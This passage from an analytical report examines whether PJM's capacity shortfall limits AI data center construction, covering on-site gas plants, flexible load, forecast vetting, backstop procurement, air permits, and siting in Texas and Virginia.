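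OpenAI's site in Shackelford County, Texas, is larger. In September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues reported that it was about to start operating off-grid, with 1.4 GW of computing equipment and more than 500 reciprocating engines of 4.25 MW each. Together the engines can supply at least 2.1 GW, about 50% more than the computing equipment needs. The extra capacity has to power cooling and make up for engines that are broken or under repair. The failure of one engine removes only about 0.2% of the total capacity.

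A company can also build its own power plants and still use the grid. SoftBank plans about 10 GW of data centers in Ohio, along with about 10.2 GW of gas generation and new high-voltage lines (Howland, 2026, *PJM plans to study SoftBank's Ohio AI project under state agreement approach*). If the plants were combined-cycle units at the 78% rating, they would provide about 8 GW of accredited capacity. But 10 GW of ordinary load would raise PJM's capacity requirement by 9.4 GW, so SoftBank would have to build more generation, buy the remaining capacity or accept power cuts during a shortage.

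SemiAnalysis's forecasts support both sides of the wider dispute. It expects the grid to fall short, but it also expects US data center construction to keep growing because on-site power will supply well over half of new data centers from 2028. Both forecasts can be right if as many on-site plants are built as it expects. The firm sells data on energy projects and equipment makers, so it benefits from interest in on-site power. Outsiders can't check most of the figures behind its forecasts.

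### Using less power for a few hours a year

Utilities build the grid for the highest demand of the year, so much of it sits idle the rest of the time. A data center that could cut its use at the peaks might run on existing power plants for nearly all other hours. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), a Duke University study, estimated how much new load the grid could serve this way.

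They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid regions, which together cover 95% of US peak demand. For each region they added a constant new load to every hour and compared the total with the highest demand on record for that season. Whenever the total went over the record, the new load had to give up the excess. They then looked for the size of load at which:

energy cut in a year ÷ (new load × 8,760 hours) = 0.25%

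The national total was 76 GW. PJM had the largest share, at 13.3 GW. Its share would rise to 17.8 GW if the new load gave up 0.5% of its energy, and to 23.6 GW if it gave up 1%. The 13.3 GW is almost twice the shortfall in PJM's July auction and equals roughly two years of its forecast growth in demand.

A cut of 0.25% equals 22 hours a year at full power, but on average across the regions, the cuts were spread over 85 hours and lasted 1.7 hours at a time. In nearly 90% of those hours, the new load kept at least half its power. A company could cover the gap with batteries or backup generators, move work to another region or slow its chips. Google has already reduced non-urgent computing during grid emergencies in several places, including Oregon and Nebraska. A site built for 99% uptime already allows for about four times as much lost time, though these cuts would come on top of its ordinary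 outages.

Giving up 22 hours of operation a year to open perhaps a year sooner looks like a very good trade for a company facing a long wait. It looks worse once the site is connected. At SemiAnalysis's estimate of $100 billion a year in revenue, 22 idle hours would cost $250 million, more than the $203 million capacity bill. A company with that revenue would rather buy capacity, if PJM had any to sell, or run backup generators.

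Norris and colleagues call the Duke figure a first-order estimate and write that it does not show the US can do without new plants or lines. They left out transmission limits, so the 13.3 GW for PJM does not show whether a particular site in Northern Virginia could connect. They also left out plant failures. PJM worries most about cold mornings when many plants fail at once, and cuts in such an emergency could last much longer than 1.7 hours. The estimate is too low in one respect, because it does not count the reserves that utilities hold above past peaks. However, PJM no longer has its full reserve, and demand growth since 2024 has probably used up some of the spare capacity they found.

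The practical obstacles are at least as large. Ostrovsky, who cites the 76 GW figure to support his case, concedes that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect commercial and regulatory problems to slow it. FERC's rejection of connect and manage also removed the regional rule that would have applied it across PJM. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* reports that a federal advisory board saw a role for moving inference between regions but thought flexible use would not remove the need for new power plants.

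### The largest data centers keep growing

In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for power capacity in a single data center had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is growth of about 130% a year. If power were already stopping the leading AI companies, the growth of their biggest sites should have slowed.

Computing capacity at the largest site has grown faster still, doubling every seven months according to Epoch AI. The two rates imply that each watt supports about 40% more computing every year, close to Epoch's separate estimate of how fast AI hardware is becoming more efficient. A fixed supply of power would therefore slow the growth of computing without stopping it, as long as companies could keep replacing their chips.

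Some of this growth took place in PJM, including at New Carlisle and Prometheus, which have each held the record for computing capacity. Epoch AI (2025) also found that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data center in two years or less. The region's shortage has evidently not stopped the richest companies from building very large sites there.

But a record tracks only the most successful project at any time, not the industry's total computing. It would keep rising if one company found a good site while dozens of others waited for a connection. Epoch's wider data is also incomplete, covering 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The trend also can't show how fast the sites would have grown with unlimited power. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for AI chips as greater than supply, so a chip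 shortage may have slowed them too.

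## Where the two cases part: demand, on-site power and location

Both cases agree that PJM bought less capacity than it wanted for 2028/2029. They differ on how much of the forecast demand will appear, on whether on-site power can arrive in time, and on whether AI companies lose anything by building outside PJM.

### How data centers enter the forecast

PJM keeps no queue of data centers waiting to connect, so it relies on utilities to report them. It asks for their figures in July, reviews them in the autumn and publishes a forecast in January. *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2025) lists the checks PJM applied. Only projects that PJM calls firm, meaning those with a signed service or construction agreement, could affect the capacity auction. Unless a utility had evidence for another figure, PJM assumed that a data center would use 70% of the power it requested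 and take at least three years to reach that level.

A 500 MW request with a signed contract would therefore add 350 MW to the forecast after three years or more. In most areas, the same request without a contract would add nothing before 2030 and at most 175 MW afterward. PJM halved such requests and then cut many of them again to fit national estimates of data center growth.

The checks matter because one data center can appear in several utilities' figures. A developer may apply to utilities in different states and keep whichever site gets power first, and land speculators file requests for projects they hope to sell. Kelly-Detwiler (2025), in *Insufficient Data Center Load Forecasting Likely a Big Part of PJM's Problem*, cites a former Google director who thought there could be five or ten requests for every data center built. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), the state's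 consumer advocate, calculated that utilities had asked PJM to add 32 GW for 2028, up from about 19 GW in the previous forecast.

A contract with a deposit makes duplicate requests less likely, since few developers would pay for two substations to build one data center. It doesn't show that the data center will open on time. For the 2027 forecast, utilities also had to ask customers whether they had filed the same request elsewhere, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026). This check depends on customers answering honestly.

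In January 2026, PJM cut its forecast for the 2028 summer peak by 4,414 MW, or 2.6%. Power Magazine's *PJM Dials Back Near-Term Load Outlook but Maintains Steep Long-Term Growth Trajectory* (2026) attributes the lower near-term figures to tighter checks on large loads and to new assumptions about electric vehicles and the economy. PJM raised its long-run forecast at the same time. It now expects a summer peak of about 222 GW in 2036, nearly 66 GW more than in 2026, Utility Dive reported.

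R Street Institute's *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts* argued that the forecast cut could turn the 2027/2028 shortfall into a surplus. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought developers had only delayed their projects and that PJM would still run short. PJM's own figures still showed a gap of about 2.6 GW for 2027/2028, and its July auction fell short by 6,831 MW even though it used the lower forecast for 2028. Jefferies was therefore right about the auction, but the auction result depends on a forecast, so it can't show how many data centers will open.

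### The backstop procurement

PJM plans to fill the 2028/2029 gap through its backstop procurement. PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) sets out the plan it filed with FERC on July 31. PJM would buy up to 6,831 MW from new power plants and other new resources, including customers who newly agree to cut their use. Contracts could last 15 years. At the average price limit of $555 per megawatt-day, the full target would cost:

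6,831 MW × $555 × 365 days ≈ $1.38 billion a year

The new resources would have until June 2032 to start operating, so some could arrive four years after the start of the delivery year whose gap they are supposed to fill. PJM is also introducing data center companies to power developers so that they can sign contracts directly. Each qualifying megawatt under these contracts reduces the amount PJM has to buy.

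On September 29, the day before PJM had planned to start taking bids, FERC accepted most of the plan but suspended it for five months. *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC's concerns centered on how PJM would divide the cost. Boswall and colleagues had raised a similar problem in August: PJM would sign contracts running as late as 2043 without any data center committed to paying for them, and no state had yet passed the rules needed to charge data centers. If the expected data centers never opened, households could have to pay.

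*PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) describes the amended plan PJM filed on October 29. The plan would divide the cost according to the growth in large loads between the summer of 2026 and 2028/2029. Bidding would run from March 1 to March 28, 2027, with results on May 10. PJM had wanted the results before its auction for 2029/2030, but that auction will now come first.

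PJM will also recalculate the target. According to Howland, Jefferies estimated in November that it could fall to 630 MW because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large loads. If lower demand explained the whole drop of about 6,200 MW, peak demand would have to be roughly 6,600 MW lower, since each megawatt of peak adds 0.94 MW to the requirement. PJM had been expecting its peak to grow by nearly 7,000 MW a year, so a one-year delay in that growth would remove most of the shortfall.

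It is unclear whether developers canceled the projects behind the lower forecasts, delayed them, moved them or found other power. For AI, the reason matters more than the size of the reduction. If the projects were duplicates, the shortage was never as large as it looked. But if developers are waiting for substations, the grid is slowing AI even though the lower forecast makes PJM's supply look more adequate. Projects that moved or switched to on-site power would suggest that companies can work around PJM.

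Some evidence supports each explanation. Jefferies attributed January's cut to delays, while Boswall and colleagues write that many developers have given up on PJM and are going elsewhere or planning their own power supply. Utilities may also have become more cautious, because under the amended plan a higher forecast would raise their area's share of the backstop's cost.

### Disputes over supply and cost

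Boswall and colleagues also argue that PJM has more power than it estimates. Their version of its reserve model shows another 3.8 GW of dependable supply, or 56% of the original backstop target. They say PJM's model does not properly account for the extra power gas turbines produce in cold, dense air, or for the steps owners have taken to protect their plants against freezing since a severe winter storm in December 2022. Both effects are plausible, but the 3.8 GW estimate depends on how well SemiAnalysis, which sells access to its version, reproduced PJM's model.

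Almost a year before that critique, PJM (2025) told state regulators in a letter that an independent consultant would review the data, methods and calculations in its accreditation model. The letter shows that PJM took doubts about the model seriously, but it does not address the 3.8 GW. If SemiAnalysis's and Jefferies' estimates were both right, PJM would have enough capacity for 2028/2029.

A study by the consultancy Synapse Energy Economics for the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission shows the danger of too little supply. In its worst case, PJM would have supply failures on more than 13 days a year (DiGangi, 2026, *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*), about 130 times the standard of one day in ten years. This case assumes that demand keeps growing and supply does not keep up, so it can't show whether the demand forecast is right.

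Customers are already paying for data centers that have only been forecast. PJM's independent market monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in capacity charges from the last four auctions to data centers. In the auction for 2027/2028, forecast data centers raised the capacity price by 61%, while existing and committed ones raised it by 4%, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026), which summarizes the monitor's findings for industrial customers.

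Data centers' share of the total wholesale power bill is much smaller. It was 9% for the part of 2026 covered by *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, 2026). The capacity figure is higher because the auction charges for demand expected in later years, and because extra demand raises the price every customer pays.

In November the monitor joined consumer advocates in asking PJM to postpone the December auction until it takes data centers out of the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). That could lower bills but would not supply more power to the data centers that do open.

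### Whether on-site power can arrive in time

The 75 GW of firm orders for on-site power is generator capacity, while the roughly 3 GW that Holbrook and colleagues expect to be running by the end of 2026 is the computing equipment those generators supply. The Shackelford County site in Texas has about 1.5 MW of engines for every megawatt of computing equipment. At that ratio, 75 GW of generators could run 50 GW of equipment, so about 6% of the ordered capacity would be in use.

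Much of the gap exists because the orders are so new. Customers placed about 20 GW in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Holbrook and colleagues expect running capacity to at least double each year for several years. If it exactly doubled each year, it would reach 12 GW by the end of 2028 and 48 GW by the end of 2030. The present orders could therefore take about four years to become working sites, and only some of those sites will be in PJM.

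A lack of financing can stop a project before construction begins. A developer could once secure a large grid-connected site for a few million dollars, but an off-grid plant can cost billions. Lenders want a signed customer before they lend. The customer wants a credible opening date, and the developer can't offer one without paying deposits on the generators. xAI avoided this by building its own plant. Other companies hire specialist suppliers such as VoltaGrid, which own the generators and sell the power under long contracts.

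Air permits depend on how much pollution a plant could emit if it ran at full power all year. Above 250 tons of any one pollutant, most gas plants of this kind need a full federal review that can add years. Take generators that emit 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour:

259 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.10 g/kWh ≈ 250 US tons a year

A gigawatt campus would far exceed the limit unless it used cleaner equipment. Northern Virginia has a stricter 100-ton limit because of its ozone pollution, so the same generators would reach it at about 104 MW. Developers can promise to run a plant for fewer hours, but regulators have to believe them. At Project Jupiter, a New Mexico campus for Oracle and OpenAI, the developer proposed two plants that would each stay just under 250 tons. After more than 7,000 public comments, the developer withdrew the plans in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells. The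 state's supreme court paused the new permit proceeding in August.

Project Jupiter also lacks a pipeline. The gas supply was due in August 2026, but the pipeline company has moved the date to February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May and the full supply in mid-2028. Other sites can truck in compressed gas while they wait, but a permanent plant needs a firm contract for enough gas at its own meter, and a nearby pipeline may have no spare capacity.

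The worker shortage affects both the power plant and the data center. SemiAnalysis estimates that data center construction will be 288,000 workers short in 2027, and electricians do about 30% of the work on site. Engines are quicker to get than large turbines, but installing them takes many of the electricians that the data center needs.

Nebius, which rents out AI computing, ran into the permit problem inside PJM's territory. It had planned to burn gas to power its New Jersey site, but after permitting delays it switched to 328 MW of fuel cells under a ten-year power agreement, citing faster deployment and easier permits. The switch shows that a company can solve a permit problem by choosing different equipment. Permitting still caused a delay, though, and PJM had no part in it.

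Fuel cells don't remove every local obstacle either. Ohio issued an air permit for a 72.9 MW installation at an Amazon site in Hilliard, which is also in PJM, and the city then appealed the permit.

### Where companies are building

Companies are building gigawatt-scale campuses both inside and outside PJM. In the table, Epoch AI's figure for New Carlisle covers all the power the site draws. SemiAnalysis's figures for the sites outside PJM cover either the computing equipment's power or the generators' capacity, so the sizes are not directly comparable.

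| Campus | Location | Power | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | Indiana, in PJM | 1.1 GW for the whole site | Operating |
| Prometheus (Meta) | Ohio, in PJM's territory but off-grid | About 1 GW | First power plant began operating in August 2026 |
| SoftBank campuses | Ohio, in PJM | About 10 GW | Planned |
| Shackelford County (OpenAI) | Texas | 1.4 GW of computing equipment | Close to opening in September 2026 |
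| Colossus 2 (xAI) | Tennessee, with its power plant in Mississippi | 1.2 GW of generators | State approved permanent plant in March 2026 |
| Project Jupiter (Oracle and OpenAI) | New Mexico | 1.3 GW of computing equipment | Full gas supply expected in mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's Texas campus | Texas | More than 1.5 GW of generators | Planned |

The sites outside PJM are SemiAnalysis's examples of on-site power, so the table can't show what share of the industry has left the public grid. It does show that PJM has not lost the largest projects. Mooney put the region's share of US data centers at about 40% in 2025 and thought the number of signed contracts could mean a larger share later. That preliminary estimate came before utilities last cut their forecasts.

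Some growth may also be shifting within PJM. In January 2026, PJM lowered its 2031 peak forecast by 3.7 GW in the American Electric Power zone, which includes much of Ohio, and raised it by the same amount in northern Illinois, according to Utility Dive. The matching figures don't prove that any particular project moved.

### Virginia and Texas

Northern Virginia has long waits for transmission lines, and the co-location rules there are still changing. Texas has its own grid operator, ERCOT, and has moved faster on co-location. In May 2026, state regulators approved an arrangement between a 1,099 MW gas plant and a 760 MW data center in Freestone County. When ERCOT needs the power, the data center has 30 minutes to cut its use or switch to backup, and the plant must send its full output to the grid.

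A company in Texas can also build its own gas pipeline within the state under one main regulator, the Texas Railroad Commission, although it may need federal permits to cross water. The company can't force landowners to sell if the pipeline serves only its own site, so it may have to change the route if one of them refuses.

Texas can issue air permits very quickly. It authorized a proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant in 26 days for a $900 fee. But Holbrook and colleagues warn that such a permit doesn't show that the project has a customer, money or gas. The rules are also stricter around Dallas and Houston, where the limit for nitrogen oxides is 25 tons, a quarter of Northern Virginia's, so the permitting advantage is greatest in rural areas. Texas also faces power shortages, since the data centers planned there would need more power than its grid can now supply.

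### Whether AI computing can move

Distance from users matters less for inference than a common rule of thumb suggests. The rule holds that training can go anywhere but inference has to be near users. Light travels through fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, and Dallas is about 1,900 kilometers from Northern Virginia, so a round trip takes at least 19 milliseconds, or perhaps 30 on real cable routes. A chatbot often takes several hundred milliseconds to begin an answer and several seconds to finish it, so few users would notice the added delay. Even an AI agent that sent 100 requests to a distant model, one after another, would lose only about three seconds.

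Some inference needs to run close to its users or data. Live speech allows less delay, and a model that constantly reads a company's database works best near that database. Cloud providers also copy data between neighboring buildings so that a service keeps running if one building fails, and this copying requires delays of no more than a millisecond or two. These needs favor Northern Virginia, where much of the older cloud computing is, but they don't require every chatbot or coding agent to run there.

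Training doesn't have to happen near users, but its chips must exchange results constantly. Within one campus, they can do this over fast local networks. If a company splits a training run among several sites, each site can process different data and then share its changes to the model. For a model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, one full set of changes is 2 terabytes. Sending it in ten seconds takes 1.6 terabits per second, which a modern long-distance fiber link can carry. The company also has to keep one slow or broken site from delaying the others.

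Epoch AI concluded in October 2025 that it would be feasible to spread a 10 GW training run over about two dozen sites on a network thousands of kilometers long. The sites would need about 420 MW each on average, less than half of what Prometheus or New Carlisle uses, so a company could combine several regions' spare power for one run. The run would still need 10 GW in total, and finding two dozen large sites could take longer than expanding an existing one.

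### Why companies choose other places

A data center outside PJM should count as displaced by PJM's grid limits only if the company would have stayed had a grid connection been available on the same date. Meta fairly clearly avoided the grid with Prometheus, but it remained in Ohio. Nebius stayed in New Jersey and changed its generators because of permits.

Other choices have little to do with a shortage of power. xAI built Colossus 2 in Memphis, a few hundred meters from the Mississippi border, but put its power plant in Mississippi, where the state let the turbines run without an air permit for up to a year as temporary equipment. In Sweetwater, Texas, a developer's plan to finance its project with future local tax revenue includes a $120 million gas pipeline extension. Cheap land and gas, tax support and quick permits would attract some companies to Texas even if PJM had power to spare,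 while local opposition can delay a site in either region.
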